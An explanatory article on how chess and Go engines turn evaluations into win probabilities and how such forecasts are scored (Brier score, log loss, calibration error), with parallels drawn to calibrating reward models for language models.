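# Calibrating learned value estimates in game engines, and what it implies for reward models

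## Scores, probabilities and calibration

A chess or Go engine is a program that plays or analyses the game. Given a position, it returns a move and a number for how good the position is for one side. Many engines now present that number as a chance of winning, or convert it into one. Developers of language models use similar scores. They train a second network, called a reward model, to score the language model's answers, and they use the scores to pick answers or to steer further training. It is easy to treat either kind of score as a probability. Anyone can check whether an engine's score is accurate as a probability, because every game ends in a known result. The check is harder for language models, and it is sometimes unclear which result to check against.

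### How an engine arrives at its number

One of an engine's two main parts is its evaluation function, which gives a single position a value without looking ahead. For decades programmers wrote these functions by hand. The functions counted material (a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5, a queen as 9) and added corrections for such things as king safety. Most strong engines now use a neural network instead.

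The second part is search. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human player, explain it through the classic minimax procedure. The program tries each of its own moves and each of the opponent's replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's two replies lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White. After the second, they lead to +1 and +0.5. Black will choose the lower number each time, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +0.5, and White should play the second. The program then repeats the search, going one half-move deeper each time, until time runs out. A chess player has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later, so a full search would get only perhaps eight or ten half-moves deep. Stockfish goes much deeper by discarding most branches.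 At depth 50, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move on average.

Most Go engines don't search by minimax, which passes up the value of the single best line. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the method used by KataGo, a strong open-source engine. KataGo adds positions to its search tree one at a time, uses its network to estimate the value of each new position, and values a move by the average of all the estimates below it. It gives more of the remaining visits to moves that have a good average or that the network initially rated as plausible.

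### Ranking, measuring, forecasting

An engine's evaluation can rank moves, measure the size of an advantage, or forecast the result, and KataGo reports these separately. Its manual for programmers, *Analysis Engine*, shows the output for a sample position with Black to move. One field ranks the candidate moves and puts the point Q5 first. Another gives the lead after Q5 as 8.2 points, where each point of the board that a player occupies or surrounds at the end of the game counts as one. A third forecasts the result as a win rate of 87%. The lead and the win rate appear to be White's, which would make Q5 Black's best move in a bad position.

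The lead and the win rate are related, but neither determines the other. An eight-point lead is a near-certain win with two moves left, but much less safe when most of the board is still empty. The manual defines the lead as the number of points one would have to take away to make the game even, so it describes the current position. The manual also lists a fourth number, the average final margin if KataGo played the game out against itself. In the sample, that margin is 10.4 points, two more than the lead. The manual advises users to prefer the lead because KataGo does not play purely to maximise its margin, which may bias the margin forecast.

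Chess has no points to count, and its traditional unit of advantage, the pawn (or centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn), is a poor measure of a player's chances. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a post from the project behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, explains that a player one pawn down can usually avoid losing, a player two pawns down usually loses, and going from ten pawns down to eleven changes nothing. The chess server Lichess likewise notes that, when reviewing a game, a move that loses 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but hardly matters once the game is decided. Both projects therefore moved towards forecasting the result.

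### From scores to probabilities

A chess game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so a full forecast consists of three probabilities that sum to one. LCZero's sample output gives them in thousandths as 395, 324 and 281, or a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. Tournaments award one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so the expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Here it is 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557.

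The expected score is a convenient single number, but it doesn't show how likely each result is. A certain draw has an expected score of 0.5, and so does a position that each side wins half the time. LCZero's post describes a game from an engine championship in which Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 for every move from move 22 onwards, while Leela's forecast probability of a draw stayed below one half until move 50. The game ended in a draw, but that result alone doesn't show which forecast was better.

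Most of the game results that engines learn from come from self-play, in which an engine plays against itself or a near-equal version of itself. Self-play is cheap, and developers can generate as many finished games as their budget allows. KataGo's main training run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days.

An engine whose network does not output probabilities needs a curve that turns its score into one. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

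σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z can be any real number, and e is about 2.718. The curve is S-shaped. It is just above zero far to the left, rises most steeply at z = 0, where its value is exactly one half, and levels off just below one far to the right. Its value is 0.73 at z = 1, 0.88 at z = 2, and 0.98 at z = 4. The curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so σ(−1) is 0.27, and a gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Chess ratings use a version of the same curve, applied to the difference between two players' ratings, in which a player rated 200 points higher has an expected score of 0.76.

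Lichess sets z to the centipawn score times 0.00368. With this scaling, losing 300 centipawns lowers a player's win percentage from 50% to 25% when the score starts at 0, but only from 98.8% to 96.5% when it starts at +1200.

The choice of curve does not affect the ranking of moves. For example, three candidate moves with scores of 2, 1 and 0 in arbitrary units stay in the same order under three versions of the logistic curve: the plain one, a flatter one that first divides the score by four, and one that first subtracts two.

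| Move | Score s | σ(s) | σ(s/4) | σ(s − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 62% | 50% |
| B | 1 | 73% | 56% | 27% |
| C | 0 | 50% | 50% | 12% |

Every column ranks A first, B second and C third, as would any increasing function of the scores. A program that only has to choose a move can therefore use any of the four columns and will play A each time. But the columns give conflicting forecasts of how often A wins, at 88%, 62% or 50%, and at most one of these can be right. The relative sizes of the gaps also change. In the raw scores A leads B by as much as B leads C, while in the third column the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

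This freedom applies to the final scores of the candidates, but inside the search it depends on the method. Minimax only compares values, so applying the same strictly increasing function to all of them doesn't change its choice. It can change the choice of a search that averages values. Suppose one move leads to two positions scored 10 and 0, and another to two positions scored 4 each. The first move has the higher mean, 5 against 4. If the scores are first passed through the logistic curve, the means are 0.75 and 0.98, and the second move is higher. The scale of the estimates therefore matters in an engine that averages, even if its user only wants a move.

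### Calibration, and over which games

A forecast of 70% is calibrated if the events that receive it happen 70% of the time. One game cannot show whether it was right. The test needs many positions with the same forecast: collect every position to which the engine gave a 70% chance of winning, count the wins, and compare, then do likewise for 60%, 80% and the rest. (Calibration is only part of what makes a forecast good, and proper scoring rules, the subject of the next section, test the other part too.)

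The count depends on whose games it includes. In a given position, one side might have a small but lasting advantage that takes forty accurate moves to convert. That side might win 90% of games between strong engines from there, and 60% of games between amateurs. A curve that assigns the position 90% is calibrated for the engines and badly overconfident for the amateurs. A single curve fitted to an equal mixture of both kinds of game would give 75%, which is right for the mixture but wrong for each group. A probability's reference population is the set of players, conditions and positions on which it was fitted or tested, and a claim of calibration is incomplete unless it specifies that population.

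Since late 2022, a displayed advantage of one pawn in Stockfish has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent when each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Under these conditions, a position evaluated at zero is almost always a draw, so a side that is one pawn up hardly ever loses and its expected score is about 0.75. Stockfish's developers add that faster games produce fewer draws, and that a side with a negative evaluation may still win against a weak opponent. Lichess converts the same one-pawn advantage to 59%, a figure intended to be meaningful to human players.

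Anyone who wants a win probability for another group of players has to estimate it from that group's games. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a post on Lichess, does this for top human players. It uses Stockfish to evaluate about 4,500 recent tournament games, keeps those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the two ratings were within 50 points of each other, and records how the players scored after reaching a given advantage. Without the limit on the rating gap, a good score might come from the stronger player and not from the position. Since 2024, KataGo has instead offered an optional second network, which its developers trained on human games and which gives a separate win rate for players of whatever rank the user selects.

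### The same question about reward models

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number rating the response's quality. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. They may then use it to choose the best of several responses, or as the signal in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model (the "policy") to produce higher-scoring responses. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of the whole. A value function estimates the reward still to come from an unfinished response if a given policy writes the rest. Of the three, the value function is the most similar to an engine's evaluation.

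Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the probability that a judge prefers one response to another as σ(r₁ − r₂), the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 yield 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because adding a constant to every score leaves the difference unchanged. A single score on its own is therefore not a forecast, although Lambert also writes that reward models output the probability that a text is "of high quality".

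The output of a reward model could be a ranking, a measurement or a probability. If it is a probability, the event could be that a human judge would prefer this response to that one, that the final answer is correct, that this particular step is valid, or that the current policy will reach a correct answer from here. These events can have different probabilities. Lambert notes that the usual labels for process reward models record whether a step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. For a value function, the event is clearer in at least one case. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and later rewards are not discounted, the expected reward is the probability of success. That probability is specific to one policy, much as an engine's win rate is specific to one kind of player.

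How much of this matters depends on how the scores are used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that someone who only wants to pick the best response need only learn the reward "up to a monotonic transformation", which is the freedom shown in the table above. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) treats the scores of preference-trained reward models as only an ordering, with no tie to any absolute probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) also want the scores to be calibrated, so that about 80% of the responses scored at 0.8 are correct, even as the policy changes.

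Agnihotri and Kapoor built such a reward from their own company's model, and their results show that the reference population matters outside games too. They fitted its curve on 1,024 labelled answers that other language models had written to mathematics problems, and then froze it. When they trained a small model only on problems it had mostly failed before, the reward gave the model's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

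## How probability forecasts are scored

A single game cannot test a probability, so testers use a formula called a scoring rule to give each forecast a penalty based on the forecast and the result, then average the penalties over many games. Meteorologists developed much of the theory because they issue probabilities of rain and soon find out whether it rained. The theory is simplest with two possible results, so we start by assuming that White either wins or loses.

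### The Brier score and log loss

Let q be the forecast probability that White wins, and let y be 1 if White wins and 0 if White loses. The two most common scoring rules are:

Brier score = (q − y)²

Log loss = −ln(q) if White wins, −ln(1 − q) if White loses

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. If a forecast gives White a 0.7 chance of winning, its Brier score is 0.09 if White wins and 0.49 if White loses. Its log loss is 0.357 if White wins and 1.204 if White loses. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit. If White loses, a forecast of 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6, a forecast of 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, and a forecast of 1 has an infinite log loss.

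Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the first rule for the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters there could improve their scores under some systems by "hedging", or forecasting something other than what they expected, and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. The original version adds up the squared differences between forecast probabilities and outcomes for all possible results, so with two results it is twice the modern figure and runs from 0 to 2. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have given a worse score of 0.42.

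### Why the true probability scores best

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Both rules above are strictly proper, and the proofs are short when there are only two possible outcomes.

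Suppose White wins with probability p and the forecaster reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q. The term before it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the true probability is the single best forecast. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the average penalty, whatever p is.

The expected log loss is

L(q) = −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

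and its slope is

dL/dq = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. L therefore falls until q reaches p and then rises.

Some natural rules fail this test. One is to pay forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened: 0.7 if they said 70% and White won, 0.3 if White lost. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance and reports q expects to earn

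0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which keeps growing as q grows. The honest report of 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, and a report of 1 earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and reject it "despite its intuitive appeal". Penalising the plain distance between q and y has the same flaw, because that distance is one minus the linear payment.

Properness matters for programs as well as people, because training adjusts a network towards the outputs that score best. An improper rule would therefore train it to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery explain that with a strictly proper rule, the model with the best average score approaches the true one as data accumulate, provided the true one is among the candidates. Developers also use scoring rules as rewards for language models that state their confidence, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions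 in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

### Three forecasters and a hundred games

Suppose 100 games start from two kinds of position, 50 from each. White's true probability of winning is 0.9 from the first kind and 0.3 from the second, and the results match exactly, with 45 wins and 15 wins. Forecaster A gives White a 0.6 chance in every game. Forecaster B gives the true probabilities. Forecaster C also distinguishes the two kinds but exaggerates the difference, giving 0.99 and 0.1.

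| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Log loss | Linear payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.468 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.1 | 0.174 | 0.617 | 0.78 |

C's Brier score, for example, is the average of penalties of 0.0001 for each of 45 wins, 0.9801 for each of 5 losses, 0.81 for each of another 15 wins and 0.01 for each of another 35 losses. The penalties total 17.4, or 0.174 per game. Both proper rules rank B first. The linear rule ranks C first, and it would give a score of 0.80 to a forecaster who rounded every forecast to 1 or 0.

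C's Brier score is much closer to B's than to A's, but its log loss is closer to A's. The five games that White lost after C forecast 0.99 account for over a third of C's total log loss. If C had forecast 0.999 instead, its log loss would rise to 0.728, worse than A's, while its Brier score would rise only from 0.174 to 0.175. So two strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even though both rank the true probabilities first.

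Someone who uses a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision acts when the probability exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Gneiting and Raftery describe a proper scoring rule for two outcomes as a weighted total of the losses at every threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Log loss is the better choice for a user who cares whether events forecast at 99% happen 99% of the time, and the Brier score is better for one who doesn't want a few extreme misses to dominate the average.

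Accuracy, the share of games in which the result forecast as likelier happened, is a much blunter measure. B and C both reach 80%. Accuracy can even improve while the probabilities get worse. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, while its log loss on them got worse.

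### Uncertainty, resolution and reliability

A's score is worse than C's, yet A is perfectly calibrated: it gave 60% to 100 positions and White won 60 of the games. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, divided the Brier score into three parts that account for this:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

To compute them, a tester groups the positions by forecast. For each group k, let w be its share of all positions, q its forecast and f the fraction of its games that White won, and let F be the fraction that White won overall. Then:

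- uncertainty = F(1 − F)
- resolution = the sum over groups of w(f − F)²
- reliability = the sum over groups of w(q − f)²

Uncertainty depends only on the games. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate positions with different prospects, so higher is better. The reliability term, despite its name, measures miscalibration, so lower is better and zero means perfect calibration.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
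|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| B | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.024 | 0.174 |

A is calibrated but uninformative. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the overall frequency is always a reliable forecast, but that few people would find it informative. C separates the positions exactly as well as B and scores worse only because of the probabilities it assigns.

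Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the split with almost no algebra, by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts. The first set is the original forecasts. The second replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given, which is a simple form of recalibration. The third gives the event's overall frequency every time. Reliability is the first score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. If the original forecasts are C's, the recalibrated ones are B's and the constant ones are A's, so reliability is 0.174 − 0.150 = 0.024 and resolution is 0.240 − 0.150 = 0.090.

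Recalibration can thus turn C into B, but it can't turn A into B, because A's forecasts don't distinguish good positions from bad ones. The same limit applies to the curves that convert an engine's score into a probability. A better curve reduces the reliability term, but adding resolution requires a better evaluation or a deeper search.

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score, including log loss, splits in this way. In the example, the log-loss version has an uncertainty of 0.673, a resolution of 0.205 and, for C, a reliability term of 0.149. C's exaggeration therefore cancels 73% of the benefit from resolution under log loss, compared with 27% under the Brier score.

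The formulas need several positions with exactly the same forecast, but a neural network seldom produces the same number twice. If every forecast is different, each group holds one position and its frequency is 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that the split is then trivial, because the reliability term equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. To avoid this, testers usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and treat each bin as one group. Siegert warns that the three parts then describe a rounded version of the forecasts and may not add up to the original score.

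### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Brier's paper contains a table that bins 85 rain forecasts. It rained after only half of the forecasts in the highest bin, from 80% to 100%, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. A reliability diagram graphs this kind of table, plotting the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it at the high end. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram doesn't show how many forecasts each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half the data or only five games.

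Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the data:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of positions in the bin) × |average forecast − fraction won|

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.145 for C and zero for B. It is also zero for A, because all of A's forecasts fall into one bin, where the average forecast is 0.6 and the win rate is 60%. ECE measures only calibration, so a developer who chose between engines by ECE could pick one that gives every position the same forecast.

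Even as a measure of calibration, the ECE has faults. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. For example, a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 might hold 50 positions with a forecast of 0.62 and 50 with a forecast of 0.68. If White wins 34 of the first group and 31 of the second, the average forecast and the win rate are both 0.65. The bin then adds nothing to the ECE, although every forecast in it is off by six percentage points.

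Chance, however, raises ECE. If the true probability is 0.7, the win rate in a bin of 100 independent games will typically miss it by four or five percentage points, and in a bin of 10 games by about 14. ECE counts these misses as miscalibration, because it takes their absolute values, which can't cancel between bins. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 independent games spread evenly over forecasts from 0 to 1, ECE averages about 0.03 with ten bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) likewise describes ECE as a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins. An ECE of 0.03 therefore means little unless the tester also reports the bins and the number of games.

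*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no method can estimate calibration error accurately in every case if the forecasts cover a continuous range. The true win rate might jump up and down as the forecast moves from 0.7001 to 0.7002, and no finite sample would reveal it, so more data does not shrink the worst-case error. With real forecasters, the true win rate probably changes much more smoothly with the forecast, and some methods exploit this.

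Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, determine the bins from the data. Their method sorts the positions by forecast and fits the curve that best matches the results without sloping down. Wherever one group has a higher win rate than the next, it merges the two. The user doesn't pick a bin count but must assume that the win rate never falls as the forecast rises, an assumption that the example of 0.62 and 0.68 violates.

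Chatterjee and Barber sort the positions by forecast without grouping them into bins. They then multiply each position's error (result minus forecast) by its neighbour's error and average the products. If the forecasts are calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If, for example, the forecasts around 0.7 are all too high, neighbouring errors there tend to be negative together, which makes the average positive.

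### Wins, draws and losses

A chess forecast gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Log loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred. The Brier score becomes the sum of three squared differences between forecast and outcome, as in Brier's original formula. Neither rule reflects the fact that a draw lies between a win and a loss.

The ranked probability score takes the order of the results into account. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021), which uses it for match results, credits it to Epstein in 1969. With three possible results, it is the average of two ordinary Brier scores, one for "White wins" and one for "White does not lose". Both Brier scores are proper, so their average is too. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to a win, 10% to a draw and 40% to a loss, another gives 45%, 45% and 10%, and White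 wins. Lower is better on both scores. The first forecaster has the better log loss (0.693 against 0.799) because it gave the win a higher probability. The second has the better ranked probability score (0.156 against 0.205) because it put most of its remaining probability on a draw, which is closer to a win than a loss is.

In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, Wheatcroft (2019) used two simulation experiments to test whether a scoring rule should give credit for near misses, as the ranked probability score does. Log loss outperformed both the ranked probability score and the Brier score. In the long run, all three rules give the true probabilities the best average score, so the choice between them matters most when there are few games or when none of the candidate forecasts matches the true probabilities.

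Reducing the three probabilities to an expected score loses more information. A forecast of 5%, 90% and 5% for a win, draw and loss has an expected score of 0.5, and so does one of 30%, 40% and 30%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the expected score and the points White actually gets, both forecasts receive the same penalty whatever the result. Under log loss, a draw gives the first a penalty of 0.105 and the second 0.916. Over enough games, log loss could show which engine's draw probabilities are more accurate when they differ, as Stockfish's and Leela's do.

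Calibration is also harder to check when a game can end in a win, a draw or a loss. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, give a weather example that also applies to chess. Suppose an engine forecasts 60% win, 30% draw and 10% loss for some positions, and 40% win, 30% draw and 30% loss for equally many others. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second end in draws, then 30% of all these games are drawn, and the draw forecasts look correct when checked on their own. A stricter check groups positions by all three probabilities and shows that both forecasts are wrong, but it needs far more games to have enough in each group.

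### Positions from the same game

The error margins above assume independent results, but the dozens of positions in a chess game all share one result. If White blunders on move 50 and loses, every earlier forecast that favoured White looks worse.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, studied the same problem in American football. They invented a simplified game in which the ball moves one step left or right at random, so they could calculate the true win probability at every moment. They simulated 4,101 games of 56 plays each, about the size of a real data set, and fitted a standard machine-learning model to the results. The model was only as accurate as one fitted to half as much independent data. Using every play was still much better than keeping one per game, because the additional plays cover more kinds of situation. The usual confidence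 intervals were too narrow, and intervals that contained the true probability 90% of the time had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average.

Those figures describe the accuracy of a fitted model, and the loss can be greater when someone tests a finished forecaster. Suppose an engine forecasts 70% for 60 positions from each of 1,000 games. If the 60,000 positions were independent, the observed win rate would have a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. But there are only 1,000 results, so the standard error is 1.4 points, about eight times as large. Forecasts usually change during a game, so the increase is likely to be smaller in practice. Testers can estimate it by resampling whole games instead of single positions. Chatterjee and Barber's measure is also affected, because two successive positions often have almost the same forecast and always have the same result. The product of their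 errors therefore tends to be positive even for a calibrated engine.

Positions from one game share a result, which also affects how developers divide data between training and testing. If positions from the same game land in both sets, a network can recognise the game and recall its result. *PAWN* (2026), a study of the values of chess pieces, compared a random split of positions with a split that kept each game together. Keeping games together had a limited effect on validation error. Training error rose for seven of nine models, a sign that they were memorising less. However, those networks predicted centipawn values, and recognising a game helps more when a network predicts results.

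### Subgroups, rare events and other games

A good average score can hide large errors within subgroups. A's forecast of 60% matches the overall result of the 100 games but is off by 30 points in each half. B could have smaller errors of the same kind. Its 50 positions at 0.9 might be 25 that White always wins and 25 that White wins 80% of the time, and its scores, reliability term and ECE would stay the same. A tester can find such errors only by dividing the positions, for instance by opening or by the number of pieces left, and checking each group separately.

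Rare events have little influence on the average score. If an engine estimates White's winning chance at 99.9% when the true chance is 99%, it understates the chance of losing by a factor of ten. Yet this error adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score for each such position and 0.014 to the expected log loss, and both effects shrink further when averaged with thousands of ordinary positions. Evaluating the extreme forecasts separately requires a lot of data. In 100 independent games with a true winning chance of 99%, there is a 37% probability that White never loses, which would make the 99.9% estimate look accurate.

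Scores from different sets of games are not directly comparable, because some games are easier to forecast. An engine that correctly gives 50% to even positions has a Brier score of 0.25. One that gives 80% to positions that White wins 95% of the time gets a better score, 0.07, despite being off by 15 points. Forecasters often adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference such as the overall frequency. On this scale A gets 0, B gets 0.375 and C gets 0.275. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, although for the Brier score the incentive to misreport fades as the number of forecasts grows.

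A good score also does not carry over to other players. Suppose B forecasts the same 100 positions in amateur games, where White wins 60% of the time from the first kind and 40% from the second. B's Brier score rises from 0.150 to 0.290, which is worse than the 0.250 a forecaster would score by giving every position 50%.

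## Networks trained to predict the result of a game

A network can learn directly from finished games to predict results, so nobody has to fit a curve to its scores afterwards. The standard method comes from AlphaZero, a program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) and trained separately for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

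### The AlphaZero recipe

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called the policy, and a single number v between −1 and 1, called the value. It starts with random weights. The program plays a game against itself, running 800 simulations of its search before each move. When the game ends, the program records the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and attaches it to every position in the game, from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

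loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The second term pushes the policy p towards π, the share of search simulations given to each move a. The third term penalizes large weights θ. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

Only the first term of the loss function trains the forecast v. It is the Brier score on a different scale, so the best v for a position is the average result z over games that pass through it. That average equals the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, and (1 + v)/2 is the expected score.

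The correct v for a position is the average result of games from that position between the training players. It can differ from the result under perfect play, which in chess is always −1, 0 or +1. Suppose White has a theoretically won position, but AlphaZero in training wins from there three times in four and otherwise draws. The correct v is then 0.75. If the program later learns to win every time, the correct v for the same position becomes 1.

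### Why Leela has three outputs

A single value does not show how likely a draw is. In LCZero's sample output of 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand, v would be 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114, which is the earlier expected score of 0.557 on AlphaZero's scale. A position that White wins 11.4% of the time and otherwise draws has the same v, even though Black never wins from it and wins 28.1% of the games in LCZero's example. In Tijink's forum thread *NNUE loss function, why MSE?* (2026), Chris Bao points out that a chess position with an expected score of 0.75 is almost certainly half wins and half draws, not three-quarters wins and one-quarter losses.

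Leela Chess Zero began as a reimplementation of AlphaZero for chess and at first had the same single output. Its software gained separate outputs for a win, a draw and a loss in February 2019, and all its networks since July 2019 have had them. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) describe the usual construction in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, where they used it for a small board game. The network produces three unrestricted numbers. A step called softmax raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives three positive values that sum to one. Raw outputs of 0.2, 0 and −0.14 would give Leela's sample forecast. Training minimises log loss on the actual result.

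A program with three outputs can also set the value of a draw later. In an "Armageddon" game, a draw counts as a win for Black, so White's expected score in the sample falls from 0.557 to 0.395. However, that figure comes from ordinary chess games, and White would take more risks if a draw were useless. Leela's developers once trained the program only on Armageddon games as a test.

LCZero's post compares two draws from the same match. Leela's forecast left the draw in doubt until move 50 in the championship game described earlier, but showed a near-certain draw from early on in the other game. The expected score could have stayed close to 0.5 throughout both.

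### What distorts the results

During training, AlphaZero mixes random noise into its policy and chooses among moves in proportion to the simulations each received, so a move with 5% of the simulations is played 5% of the time. If it always played the move it rated highest, it would keep producing similar games and never learn whether the alternatives were better. In matches, it plays the move with the most simulations. The results it trains on therefore come from games in which it makes more mistakes than it does in matches.

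Small errors add up over a game. Suppose White has a won position but needs 20 accurate moves, and on each move the program has a 1% chance of randomly playing one that only draws. White then wins 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of the training games, and the network learns a value of 0.82. If almost any move won, the learned value would stay close to 1. The distortion depends on how difficult the position is, so a single correction curve applied to v can't remove it.

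Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, measured how much the average result depends on the playing conditions. In their training games, AlphaZero chose moves at random in this way only for the first 30 half-moves. White scored 54.1% in games from the end of training, 51.8% when each side had one second per move, and 50.8% with one minute per move. The correct v for the starting position is therefore about 0.08 for the training games and 0.02 for the slowest ones. White's score also fell at both steps under all nine rule variants they tried. The conditions differ in both thinking time and randomness, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

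Leela Chess Zero's developers try to remove some of the distortion. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* explains that they tuned how the amount of randomness changes during a game and added a "deblunder" step, which corrects the training data for blunders caused by that randomness. If a random move throws away a won game, the final result is a fair label for the positions after the blunder but a misleading one for those before it. A correction can replace the earlier labels with the search's estimate from just before the blunder. Those labels then depend on the engine's own evaluations, so evaluation errors can enter the training data.

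KataGo limits the problem by using randomness on fewer moves. In its main run, described by Wu, it made about three-quarters of its moves after a fast search with the noise switched off. It trained only on the remaining positions, which received a full search. The main purpose was to produce more games with the same amount of computation, because each game gives the value head only "one noisy binary result". KataGo also plays training games to the end. If an engine resigns whenever its predicted win rate is low enough, that prediction becomes the recorded result, and the training data doesn't show which of those games it would have saved.

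### Go engines that also predict points

A Go game ends with a points margin, which contains more information than the result. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built an engine that uses the margin to describe a whole range of win probabilities. Its network outputs two numbers for each position, α and β, and the program computes

win probability with x bonus points = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

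Here α is the expected lead on the board, and x includes komi, the points that compensate a player for moving second. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability rises with each extra point. If a player leads by 3 points after komi, a β of 0.5 gives an 82% chance of winning and a β of 2 gives 99.8%. The appropriate β is low in an unsettled middlegame and high in a nearly finished position.

The network learns from squared error on the game's result, but one result at one komi can't determine both the lead and β. A lead of 3 with a β of 0.5 and a lead of 0.75 with a β of 2 both give an 82% chance of winning. Morandin and colleagues therefore branched some games. They took random positions from earlier games, changed the komi until the network rated the position as even, and played on from there. In earlier experiments on a 7×7 board, the predicted margin near the end of a game was typically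 within half a point of the true one, which they could not achieve without branching.

SAI can also deliberately distort its win probabilities. When a player is far ahead, every reasonable move has a win probability near 100%, so giving away points barely lowers it. Some versions of SAI therefore search as if the winning player had fewer points, which brings the probabilities closer to 50% and makes them differ more between moves. These adjusted values help the engine win by more points, but they no longer estimate the probability of winning the actual game.

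In addition to a separate win forecast, KataGo predicts who will own each point of the board and gives a probability for every possible final margin. It trains the margin forecast with log loss and a sum of squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, which is the ranked probability score without the averaging. Wu suggests that these extra outputs help because their errors locate the network's mistakes. If the network lost because it misjudged one corner, the ownership error identifies that corner, which the result alone can't do.

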